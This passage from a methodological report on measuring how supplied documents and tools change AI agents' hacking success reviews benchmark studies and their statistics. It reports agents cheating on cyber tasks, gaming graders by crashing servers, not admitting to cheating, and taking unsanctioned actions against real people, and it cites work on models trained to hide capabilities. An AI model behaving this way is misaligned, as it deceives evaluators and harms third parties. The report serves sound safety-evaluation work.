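| Model A | 8% | 22% | 19% | 47% |
| Model B | 8% | 41% | 40% | 47% |

An evaluator who ran only the first and last conditions would report a rise of 39 points for both models. For Model A, elicitation added 14 points, the extra length subtracted 3 and the documents' content added 28. For Model B, the corresponding changes were 33, −1 and 7. Model B already had most of the ability it showed with the documents and needed better instructions to use it, while Model A depended on the documents' content.

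The documentation gain is the score in the last column minus the score with the general prompt, which is 25 points for A and 6 for B. It measures the net benefit of pasting in the documents, after the loss in performance from their length. The content effect excludes that loss, so it better measures what the information contributed.

Comparing a relevant document with an irrelevant one does not perfectly separate the effect of the content from elicitation. A relevant document may also remind the model of something it knows or suggest a more persistent approach, and a manual for accounting software will do neither. A stricter control is a similar document without the necessary facts, such as a report in the same style on a different vulnerability, which still shows the type of work involved. If this control raises the score almost as much as the right report, much of the apparent content effect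 was elicitation.

All four conditions also need the same closed network or the same fixed set of web pages, since an agent with open internet access can fetch the documents in the baseline. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI deliberately allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. That design suits a test of what a model can do with every resource, but it cannot provide a condition without documents. Internet access also carries risks. AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

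### Weak baselines and refusals

A poor general prompt inflates the content effect, much as a poor harness inflated GPT-5.5's gain from skill files. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. The error from a poor prompt could easily be larger than the effect of a manual.

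According to METR, failures on easy tasks are a warning sign that the baseline is too weak, and so are runs that end in a crash or a badly formatted answer. The evaluator can also ask a second team to improve the baseline without the documents. If the team succeeds quickly, the first figure was too low. But no amount of effort can prove that the model has no hidden capabilities left. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that trained models to hide capabilities until they received a password, notes that researchers have sometimes found latent capabilities long after a model's release. METR suggests checking the whole procedure on a model of this kind, because the evaluator knows what its weights can do. If such a model scored low with the general prompt and high with documents, the test would have counted a hidden capability as a new one.

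Refusals cause a related error, because a bare pass rate counts them as failures, as if the model had tried the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of agent runs and found refusals and faulty tool use among the problems. METR classes refusals as spurious failures because a little retraining would probably remove them. As a trusted tester, AISI can have developers' filters switched off, but most outside researchers cannot.

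Refusals distort a test of documents most when their rate differs between conditions. Suppose Model A refused 90 of its 300 runs with the general prompt but only 15 of 300 with the documents. Its 66 successes with the general prompt and 141 with the documents would then be 31% and 49% of the runs it attempted, and the gain from documentation would shrink from 25 points to 18. Refusals can also hide a real gain, if text about exploits in the documents triggers a filter. Counting refusals separately in each condition shows whether their rates differ. Dropping the refused runs only partly solves the problem, because the model may have refused the harder tasks more often. It is better to test a version that doesn't refuse.

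### Too few runs

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR gives the example of scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, a spread wide enough to suggest a problem with the task or the elicitation. Running each of 60 tasks five times helps, but the 300 runs are not independent, because runs on the same task tend to have similar results. Model B's content effect of 7 points could well be due to chance. A chance effect often disappears when the evaluator repeats the test or leaves out one or two tasks.

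The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain the evaluator wants to detect, and long tasks take a lot of computing. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. That is up to 27 billion tokens, and four conditions would need four times as many. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves computing by continuing only where estimates are still uncertain. The stopping rule has to depend on the precision of the estimates, because an evaluator who keeps going until the documents appear to help is likely to get that result eventually, even if they don't help.

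### Documents that contain the answer

A document can leak the solution even when nobody intended it to. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave an existing hacking agent, D-CIPHER, a web search tool and ran it on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of competition problems from 2017 to 2023. Its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, so this gain of more than 11 points can't be attributed to documentation alone. In 63 attempts the agent copied the secret string from an outside source, and in the other 8 it retrieved a published solution and followed it. On one problem, it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the answer from it.

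Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call this solution contamination, meaning that the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. They distinguish it from grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automatic checker without doing the task. In their centre's records, at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, another set of CTF tasks, succeeded through solution contamination. On an internal set of tasks about known vulnerabilities, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the target server, which the checker accepted as an exploit. Grader gaming also matters when testing documents, because a manual that explains how to crash a server could raise the score without helping the model exploit anything.

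Telling agents not to cheat is sensible but not enough. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from AISI, reports that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tasks or went outside their scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating, which range from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no attempt succeeded undetected in its published results. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so somebody has to read the records of the runs.

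To check whether the model is copying from a supplied document, the evaluator can look for commands repeated word for word and for suspiciously fast successes. The earlier test for copying is a better check. The evaluator changes a detail of the task that matters to the solution, runs the task again with the same document, and sees whether the document still improves the result.

### Tools added along with text

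Incalmo, a software system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, shows how much software can change a result while the model stays the same. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, where an attacker has to get through several machines to reach valuable data or take control of a key machine. Given a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one of these targets in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, it did so in 37.

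Without Incalmo, the models had to write every command themselves. In the networks that the researchers examined closely, 47% to 90% of what they did was irrelevant to the attack. Even when they chose a useful step, they often got the commands wrong, and output from earlier commands filled up their contexts. With Incalmo, the model chooses a broad step, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary program code turns the choice into working commands using a library of known exploits. Other parts of Incalmo keep a database of what the attack has uncovered, work out possible routes through the network and maintain control of captured machines.

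Incalmo also adds text to the context, since its system prompt teaches the model how to use the software. That text shouldn't be credited with the 34 extra networks, because the software performs the attack steps and the instructions would be useless without it. When Singer and colleagues had language models execute the steps instead of program code, the models performed poorly, so much of the missing skill was in the code. This fits their finding that Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, succeeded in most of the networks when it had Incalmo.

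The result is still as worrying for defenders, because attackers can write software too, but it is evidence about a model combined with a particular set of tools. Tools, like documents, can fit a test too closely. In a summary of an earlier version of the study, Anthropic says that the researchers had built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind and that the networks had no active defences.

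An evaluator can separate the effects of tools and documents by varying them independently. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of runs with neither tools nor documents, 15% with documents alone, 40% with tools alone and 60% with both. The documents then raise the success rate by 5 percentage points without tools and by 20 with them. A report should give both figures, because the documents' effect depends on whether the model has tools. If a skill file includes a script, the evaluator should either make the script available in the baseline too or remove it and test the instructions on their own.

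### Contamination and the limits of an instruction

Contamination happens when solutions to the test appear in the model's training data, whereas leaked answers reach the model during the test. Contamination raises the baseline, because the model may reproduce a solution that the evaluator believes is missing from its weights, leaving less for the documents to add. It can also make documents look more useful than they are, when a few words in a report lead the model to reproduce a published solution it had partly memorised.

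Lee and colleagues tried to measure contamination by telling the agent in D-CIPHER not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the problem and to rely on its own reasoning. They reran D-CIPHER with this instruction on 180 problems from NYU CTF Bench, using each of two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Everything else stayed the same, including the limit of three attempts per problem. The number of solved problems fell from 26 to 17 for GPT-4.1 and from 23 to 18 for Gemini, or from 49 to 35 of 360 in total. They conclude that a significant part of the agent's success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

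The drop is evidence that the wording of a prompt affects the score, but the cause is less certain. If the two sets of results were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive. The experiment also lacks a control instruction, so the agent might have become more hesitant or avoided legitimate techniques it learned in training.

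An instruction to ignore pre-trained knowledge cannot remove that knowledge, because it adds text to the context and leaves the weights unchanged. Taken literally, it is also impossible to follow, since the model's ability to read code or English is itself pre-trained knowledge. Lee and colleagues meant to allow general security knowledge and forbid only remembered solutions, but a model cannot reliably tell them apart. It may have learned a technique from the same write-up it is supposed to ignore. The 35 solved problems are therefore not a reliable measure of what the agent could solve without contamination. The true figure could be lower if the agent still used remembered solutions, or higher if it avoided general knowledge it was allowed to use.

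New problems are a more dependable remedy, and *CTFusion* is mainly designed to supply them. The system enters agents in live competitions, whose problems have no published solutions yet. It presents all the agents to the organisers as one team and forwards only the first correct answer to each problem, so the agents can work separately without distorting the ranking. Across five competitions in 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 7.1% of problems, compared with 16.9% on NYU CTF Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored less than half as high on the live problems. Some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty, which Lee and colleagues could compare only roughly. They also had too few runs to calculate reliable confidence intervals.

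One drawback of using live problems to test documents is that nobody has written the relevant documents yet. The evaluator has to commission them from an expert who understands the problem but will not give away its solution. Private tasks, kept off the internet along with their documents, take longer to build but can be reused.

### How METR and AISI approach elicitation

METR and AISI wrote their guidance mainly to avoid underestimating a model, and much of it carries over to a test of documents. In its March 2024 guidelines, METR tells evaluators to improve the agent on one set of tasks, score it on another, and sort the remaining failures into three groups. Evaluators fix spurious failures, even on the scored tasks, or count those runs as successes. They may work on real failures only before scoring. The third group, which METR calls tradeoffs, covers problems that are easy to fix for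 one type of task, though the fix might do harm on others. One example is an agent so careful that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can treat tradeoffs as spurious or real, as long as they are consistent.

In the four-condition design, METR's score is closest to the result with the general prompt. If a model fails a task because it has never seen a report on a particular piece of software, the task still counts as a failure. When that report is public, the score understates what an attacker could do with the model. METR also recommends some retraining to make the model follow instructions and use tools. A test of documents can include this retraining only if the same retrained model runs in all four conditions.

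METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that sorting failures by hand can overstate capability if evaluators wrongly class failures as spurious. In a test of documents, it is just as important that evaluators apply the same standard to runs with and without them. Someone who expects the documents to help may attribute a crash to bad luck in a run with documents and to inability in a baseline run. Where possible, the person who sorts the failures shouldn't know whether a run included documents.

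In its July 2025 protocol, AISI asks evaluators to use an appropriate baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaked data and report negative results. It uses "elicitation" more broadly than METR's distinction would suggest, to cover anything that unlocks or enhances a model's abilities after training, including internet access. By that definition, supplying a manual is elicitation, and the score that matters is the highest one, with documents and tools included. AISI also wants evaluators to consider which attackers could achieve that score, since attackers differ in expertise and computing power. Evaluators who supply documents therefore need to state who could have found and selected them.

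The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adopted the broad definition in its guidance of July 2026, the most recent of the three. It warns that poor elicitation can underestimate a model's abilities and that elicitation can also fit the test too closely. Scoring should be the same for all models, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A comparison between models can therefore give each model its own general prompt, which stays the same across the four conditions. The guidance does not cover tests of agents in detail and refers readers to other sources, including METR's protocol. But METR described its recommendations in 2024 as informed guesses, and it had not yet confirmed by experiment that its categories of failure behave as it expected.

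## Testing documents that supply facts and techniques

A document as short as one sentence can help an attacker if it states that a particular program has a particular flaw. Longer documents may show where the flaw is in the code, or explain a published method for breaking that kind of system. Researchers have tested all three kinds of document on language models, but usually without all the controls in the four-condition design.

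### GPT-4 with and without a CVE description

One early test used one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that a system's owner has not yet repaired. Fang, Bindu and colleagues reproduced 15 of them in a sandbox for *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), taking 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. Their agent ran on GPT-4 and could use a browser, a command line and web search. Its prompt encouraged it to be creative and keep trying. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given a description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions.

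The documentation gain is therefore 80 points when counting the best of five attempts. In a single attempt with the description, the agent succeeded 40% of the time. The 7% probably also counts the best of five. If so, the one success without the description means one to five successful runs out of 75, or 1% to 7%, and the gain per attempt is 33 to 39 points.

Most of the evidence suggests that the description narrowed GPT-4's search rather than teaching it how to hack. Many public descriptions give no steps for exploiting the flaw, so GPT-4 had to work them out, sometimes by navigating a complicated website and writing code. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models had the same descriptions but exploited none of the flaws, apparently because they were much worse at using tools. Without the description, the GPT-4 agent typically chose one type of attack and tried variations of it without going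 back to the alternatives. It took about as many actions without the description (21) as with it (24), whereas a person who knew less about the target would probably have searched for longer.

Part of the 80-point gap might therefore reflect a weak baseline, which a better harness could have improved without any document. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) mentions a follow-up in which teams of agents that shared information exploited unpublished vulnerabilities.

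Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If the description had helped only by narrowing the search, the agent should have done about as well on the other four without it as with it. The descriptions may have contained other details that mattered, or the agent may have named the right flaw as one of several guesses and not pursued it. Five cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

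Web search is a bigger problem for the interpretation. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those with the description, so it can't simply have remembered them. But the agent could also use the description to search for write-ups of the exact flaw, or even a finished exploit, so some of the gain may have come from those other documents.

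Of the three ways to lack a capability, this looks mainly like missing knowledge. GPT-4 had the skills to exploit many of these flaws but lacked information about which flaw each target had. The 87% is the more relevant score for the risk from known, unrepaired flaws, because anyone can read the CVE entry. If nobody has discovered the flaw, there is no entry to supply, and the 7% is closer to what this agent could have done.

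### Information in steps

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with four levels of information, rather than only with or without a description. The benchmark contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the agent has to write an input that crashes the program by triggering the flaw. It succeeds if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Causing a crash is a step towards an attack, but it falls well short of breaking into a system.

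| Level | What the agent has | Comparable real situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code | Looking for unknown flaws |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | Reading a CVE entry |
| 2 | Also a trace of the crash, with function names and line numbers | Reading a detailed bug report |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired code | Studying a security update that many users have not yet installed |

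Using OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, 9.4% at level 1, and a much higher share at levels 2 and 3. The gain at level 1 is striking because the description it adds is so short, with a median of 24 words, while the median program has about 387,000 lines of code.

Part of that increase comes from the scoring. At level 0 the agent may look for any flaw, but it scores only if it finds the one the benchmark tests for, so the description also tells the agent which flaw counts. Over the whole evaluation, agents wrote 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired versions, usually because they triggered a different flaw. Wang and colleagues later ran two agents on the current versions of 431 projects without descriptions. They confirmed 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. The 3.5% score therefore understates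 what GPT-4.1 could find without documents.

Contamination may also account for some of the gain from level 0 to level 1. On the 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent succeeded on 5 at level 0 and 8 at level 1, a gain of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 6 on the older flaws. But the gain on the newer flaws is only three tasks, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between older and newer flaws for any of the four models they checked, so it is unclear whether contamination had any effect.

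More reasoning can also help as much as more information. On a sample of 300 tasks at level 1, GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of the flaws with minimal reasoning and 22.0% when it reasoned at length. This 14-point rise from the same text is more than twice what the description added for GPT-4.1, though the comparison is loose because the models differ. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning would have had a poor baseline for measuring what any document adds.

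#### Hints for a newer model

The more recent *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to attacks on whole systems. It includes 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities between them, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal computers. At the lowest level of information, the agent gets only the address of its target. At higher levels, the hints for web applications identify first the vulnerable pages and then the type of flaw on each. For the networks, the agent first gets a map and then specific CVEs and other pointers.

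| GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness | Address only | With more concrete hints | Gain | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% | 16.9 points | 20% |
| Company networks | 31.7% | 46.3% | 14.6 points | 21% |

The hints doubled GPT-5.5's success rate on the web applications, but it still failed two thirds of those tasks. Finding the right page was evidently a serious obstacle, and so were the steps after it.

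Most of these hints differ from the documents an attacker could obtain. No public source lists the vulnerable pages of an application whose flaws nobody has reported, so the web hints are better seen as a way to find the step where an agent gets stuck. The network hints that name CVEs are closer to real documents because CVE entries are public, but an attacker would still have to work out which CVE applied to which machine.

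*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) planted false clues in web CTF challenges, such as decoy addresses and fake secret strings, while leaving the real solution untouched. Agents that still found the solution typically took 20 more turns and used about 2,000 more reasoning tokens. The effect on success varied widely. On a given challenge, some models were barely affected, while others stopped solving it altogether because they followed a decoy or submitted a fake string. Agents may therefore act on specific text without checking it, so an outdated or mistaken vulnerability report could lower a model's score even though a correct one would raise it.

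### The same information, very different results

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn a crash, the end point of CyberGym's tasks, into an attack. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Every agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must run code with privileges it should not have, which it proves by retrieving a secret string. A second agent reads the record of the run to check that the exploit used the described flaw. Agents had two hours per task, and the main results come from targets with their standard defences switched off.

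| | Retrieved the secret string | Did so through the described flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 |

These agents all had more information than the GPT-4 agent had in 2024, because a triggering input shows exactly how to reach the flaw. Yet their successes through the described flaw ranged from 4 to 157. Every model received the same document, so the differences must come from the models and the way they ran.

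The spread in results partly reflects factors other than skill. Claude Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file, and the models used different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, while GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. But extra time did not let the weaker models catch up. With six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 successes, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

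In one task, GPT-5.4 was given a brief description of a flaw in the JavaScript engine and a five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of it. The flaw became known after the model's training data ended. The agent built an exploit that worked on the normal version, but it failed once the researchers switched the defences back on. Because the document supplied only a fact about the target, the model had to work out nearly everything else itself.

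The gap between the table's two columns also matters when judging how much a document helped. More than a third of the secret strings that the two leading models retrieved came through a flaw that the description did not mention. In most of these cases, the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the described one, so the description still helped by directing it to a weak part of the program. Occasionally the agent decided that the described flaw was a dead end and searched elsewhere. The description then contributed little or nothing, and it would be a mistake to credit it with the success.

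*ExploitGym* lets an evaluator withhold the vulnerability description, the triggering input and the patch independently. Its main experiments keep this information constant, so they compare models but do not measure the gain from documentation. Running the same 898 tasks without the triggering input, and then without the description as well, would measure that gain for current models on real exploitation.

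### Giving GPT-5.1 the research paper

A vulnerability description supplies a fact about one target, whereas a research paper can supply a technique, which is closer to what people usually mean by learning to hack. Cryptography CTF challenges are a convenient test of this because they often contain a weakness that a published paper has already analysed. The solver has to recognise the weakness, find the right method and turn the mathematics into a working program.

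*KryptoPilot* (Liu, Ren et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on nine difficult challenges from competitions held between 2022 and 2025. The model answered each challenge in a single turn with no document, with the abstract of the paper behind the challenge, and with the full paper. The researchers checked its reasoning by hand against the official solution, and a language model graded the code against a reference program.

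| Challenge | No document | Abstract | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in | wrong, 0% | wrong, 0% | right, 28% |
| LinearCasino | right, 60% | right, 64% | right, 100% |
| MyCurveErrorLearn | wrong, 0% | right, 12% | right, 50% |
| DangerLeak | wrong, 0% | right, 10% | right, 45% |
| babyrsa | wrong, 0% | right, 35% | right, 83% |
| recovery | right, 21% | wrong, 0% | right, 63% |
| 1515 | wrong, 0% | wrong, 0% | right, 15% |
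| tss2 | wrong, 0% | wrong, 0% | right, 10% |
| Not an active field for a reason | wrong, 0% | wrong, 0% | right, 55% |
| **All nine** | **2 right, mean 9%** | **4 right, mean 13%** | **9 right, mean 50%** |

Each cell gives the verdict on the reasoning, then the grade for the code. On seven challenges, the model reasoned wrongly without a document and correctly with the paper, and the paper never made its reasoning worse. If a paper were as likely to hurt as to help, all seven changes would be improvements only about 1 time in 128, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few challenges.

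Liu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of detailed enough knowledge, and that weak reasoning mattered less. This is plausible for choosing the right attack, which depended on having the paper, but less convincing for writing the code. With the full paper and the right approach, GPT-5.1 still earned only half marks on average, and 15% or less on two challenges. On those two, it tended to rewrite complicated algorithms from scratch even though tested versions existed, and it introduced small errors that made the code fail. Access to the tested versions might have helped it more than further reading.

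#### Who chose the paper?

The researchers picked challenges that each rely on a particular technique, so by adding the paper they also told the model which technique to use. Finding the right technique may be most of what it takes to solve a hard cryptography challenge.

The results with abstracts partly test this objection. An abstract usually indicates the method too, yet abstracts raised the number of correct answers only from two to four. If knowing the method's name were enough, the abstract should have worked nearly as well as the paper. The test is imperfect because an abstract may announce a result without making clear how it applies to the problem. In the "recovery" challenge, the model reasoned correctly alone, wrongly with the abstract and correctly again with the paper. Liu and colleagues think the vague information misled it, much as the planted clues misled agents in *AgentLSD*,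 but random variation between answers could have produced the same pattern.

The model may also have seen the papers in training. The papers and many solutions to the challenges were public, and GPT-5.1 came out after all nine competitions. In that case, the paper may only have brought out a capability the model already had. The model's failures with the abstracts suggest that it could not easily recall the details, but they do not prove that its weights lacked them. Sha and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of skill files by inventing the rules themselves.

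The grading did not involve running the code. A cipher-breaking program with one wrong parameter usually recovers nothing, so a mean grade of 50% does not imply that GPT-5.1 solved half the challenges. The grading may also favour the full-paper condition. If the reference program follows the paper's method, code written with the paper at hand will tend to resemble that program, whether or not the code works.

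Liu and colleagues also built KryptoPilot, an agent that searches for papers itself, and report that it solved 26 of 33 cryptography challenges in six live competitions. Two of the objections don't apply to this result, because nobody selected the papers in advance and no solutions were public yet. But the score cannot be credited to the papers alone, because the agent also had specialised mathematical software, stored notes and rules to keep its reasoning on track.

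#### A control that would settle it

An experiment that separates these explanations needs two sets of new challenges. The first uses methods that have been public for years. The second uses a method that a cryptographer devised for the test and wrote up privately, so no model's weights can contain it.

On the first set, the evaluator tests the model under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contains a description of an unrelated attack on the same kind of cipher, as long as the paper that explains the correct method. The second adds one sentence naming the correct method, and the third supplies the paper itself instead. If the single sentence works as well as the paper, the model already knew the method but had not recognized that it applied. If only the paper works, the model lacked the details or could not recall them.

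An unpublished method has no name the model could recognise, so on the second set the evaluator compares the model's results with the right paper to its results with the unrelated one. A large difference would be strong evidence that the right paper supplied the technique. The evaluator should run every program on freshly generated keys and count only the programs that recover the secret. Some challenges should also require a change to the method, so that copying the paper's example fails.

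A last condition places the right paper among several hundred others. Suppose the model solves 5% of the second set with the unrelated paper, 45% with the right one, and 10% when it has to find the right one itself. The right paper then raises the success rate by 40 percentage points for an attacker who already knows which paper to use, but by only 5 for one who leaves the choice to the model.

### More knowledge without more solved challenges

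Amazon's tests of its Nova Premier model seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier answered more computer security questions correctly, on topics such as types of vulnerability, secure programming and network traffic analysis, but it did no better than Nova Pro on 40 CTF challenges. Krishna and colleagues infer that the additional factual knowledge did not make the model better at carrying out attacks.

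The records of individual attempts are more informative than the totals. On a simple challenge, the model recognised how a program had been packed, then unpacked it and retrieved the secret string. On several cryptography challenges, it described a suitable attack but stopped before producing a working program. On another challenge, a content filter cut it off.

It is unclear why the model stopped. Krishna and colleagues suggest that its safety training often made it hold back, but an unfinished program looks much the same whether the model was unwilling or unable to complete it. If it was unwilling, the score reflects a safeguard and is weak evidence of what the weights can do. The scoring also counted only one response per challenge, which left the model little room to correct mistakes. Under METR's guidelines, at least the refusals would count as spurious failures.

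The result is consistent with the one from *KryptoPilot*, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. Amazon compared two sets of weights on general security questions, without documents. Liu and colleagues supplied the exact method that each challenge required. A model can improve on general questions without learning the specific technique a challenge requires.

In both tests, the model described a correct attack more often than it wrote a program that carried it out. To look for the cause in Nova Premier, an evaluator could rerun the unfinished challenges on a version that doesn't refuse, with the filters off. The first run would include no documents, and the second would include a paper on the relevant method. The results would help show whether refusals or filters had stopped the model, or whether it lacked the details of the method or the skill to write the code.

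## Testing documents that supply procedures

A security team's playbook covers what to examine first, which tools suit which kinds of program, and when to abandon an approach, but it does not usually identify the flaw in a particular system. It might give a model a method it lacks, repeat what the model already knows, or mislead it. Researchers have tested hacking agents with playbooks, lessons from past attempts, worked examples and searchable knowledge bases. These mostly helped less than documents about a specific flaw or technique, and some agents did better without them.

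### The 180-run study

Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026), in *STRIATUM-CTF*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 15 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, each with four amounts of written guidance. The challenges covered memory corruption, reverse engineering, web security and cryptography. The agent tried each challenge three times per condition, for a total of 180 runs. Each run lasted up to 60 minutes, and a person typed "Continue" about every ten minutes but gave no hints. A run counted as a success only if the agent produced a working exploit that recovered the secret string.

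The tools were the same throughout. Most used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to software. These tools checked each request before running it, rejected badly formed ones, such as those with a network port number outside the permitted range, and returned results in a fixed structure. The agent also had a general command tool with few such checks.

| Written guidance | Tokens | Successful runs | Success rate |
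|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Plus lessons from earlier debugging sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 | 82.2% |
| Plus a step-by-step method and attack templates instead | 17,253 | 38 of 45 | 84.4% |
| Plus lessons, templates and guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 | 86.7% |

The success rate rose with each increase in documentation, but the total increase was only four successful runs. A reanalysis, *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, May 2026), puts the difference between the smallest and largest sets of documents at 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to +24.6. The results are therefore compatible with more documentation slightly lowering the success rate, or raising it by more than the 16.6-point average gain in *SkillsBench*. A test for a steady upward trend gave a p-value of 0.25, meaning that a trend at least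 this strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if documentation had no effect.

The agent solved nine of the 15 challenges in every run under every condition, so the documents could make a difference only on the other six. One memory-corruption challenge accounts for most of the gap in scores between the smallest and largest document sets. The agent failed it in all nine runs with less documentation and solved it in all three runs with the full set. Without that challenge, the scores would be 35 and 36 out of 42. On one cryptography challenge, success fell from three runs out of three with tool descriptions alone to one out of three with the full set. According to notes from some runs with the most documentation, the agent forgot things and ignored instructions.

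The study did not test irrelevant text of equal length, so it can't separate the effect of the content from any harm done by 36,000 extra tokens. The three larger sets also came with an automatic tool for sorting challenges by type, so the conditions differed in slightly more than text. Hugglestone and colleagues did not record individual tool calls. Some runs failed because a tool stopped responding, which adds noise to the comparison.

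The same system, with the full documentation, won a live competition at Florida State University in November 2025, with 215 points to the best human team's 205. The challenges were new, so the system could not have memorised the solutions. But nobody entered a version with less documentation, so the win is no evidence that the documents helped.

### How many runs the comparison needed

Suppose that the true success rates are the ones observed, 77.8% and 86.7%. A common standard is to plan for 80% power, which means that a study would detect the difference in four out of five repetitions, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. For independent runs, the number needed in each condition is approximately

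$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.778$ and $p_2 = 0.867$,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.173+0.115)}{0.089^2} \approx 285.$$

With 45 runs per condition, the study had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. That chance would have reached 80% only if the full documentation had raised the success rate to roughly 97%.

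The figure of 285 assumes independent runs, but repeated runs on one challenge tend to have similar results. If the documents contain the key step for one challenge, three successes on it are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Using the same challenges in every condition cancels out differences in difficulty, but not differences in how much the documents help on each challenge.

The table of results by challenge allows a rough estimate of how many runs a study would need. Treating each challenge's change in success rate as a single observation widens the interval to about −10 to +28 points. If other challenges varied as much as these 15, a study with three runs per challenge would need about 118 challenges, or some 350 runs per condition, to detect the same average difference. An evaluator could also reach 285 runs by attempting the original 15 challenges 19 times each, which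 would give a precise result for those challenges but provide little evidence about hacking tasks in general.

### Tool feedback or easy tasks?

Chacko and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because precise tool feedback already gave the agent what written guidance normally provides. An agent that gets a quick, consistent and clearly structured result after each action can correct its own mistakes without a manual that warns against them. Their "feedback-bandwidth hypothesis" predicts that documents help more when tools return plain, unstructured output, and when success is hard to check or can only be checked late. It also predicts that documents help when they contain information the agent cannot get from the environment.

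One challenge seems to fit the last prediction. The agent had to work out a PIN from small differences in how long a program took to respond. Without guidance on timing attacks, it tried symbolic execution, a way of calculating which input leads a program to a given point, which does not help with timing. It failed all six runs with tool descriptions alone or with lessons, but succeeded in two of three with the templates and one of three with the full set. An agent can learn from an error message that its approach has failed and still not learn that a different approach exists.

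The alternative explanation is that the challenges were too easy. The agent succeeded in 77.8% of runs without any procedural documents, which left only ten failures to prevent. The full set of documents prevented a net four of them. That is 40% of the possible improvement, a larger share than GPT-5.5 gained from skill files in *SkillsBench*. On the six challenges that the agent did not always solve, its success rate rose from 44% to 67%. This 22-point rise comes from the same four runs divided by 18 instead of 45, so it is not additional evidence and is no more statistically significant than the original difference. But it does show that a gain of 8.9 points does not necessarily mean the documents were of little use.

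The evidence fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The study never varied the quality of the feedback, so it could not show that feedback made the documents unnecessary. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this ceiling effect.

An experiment could separate the two by using harder challenges and testing the documents twice, once with the structured tools and once with an ordinary command line that runs the same programs.

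| If this explanation is right | Gain from documents with structured tools | Gain with an ordinary command line |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback replaces guidance | small | large |
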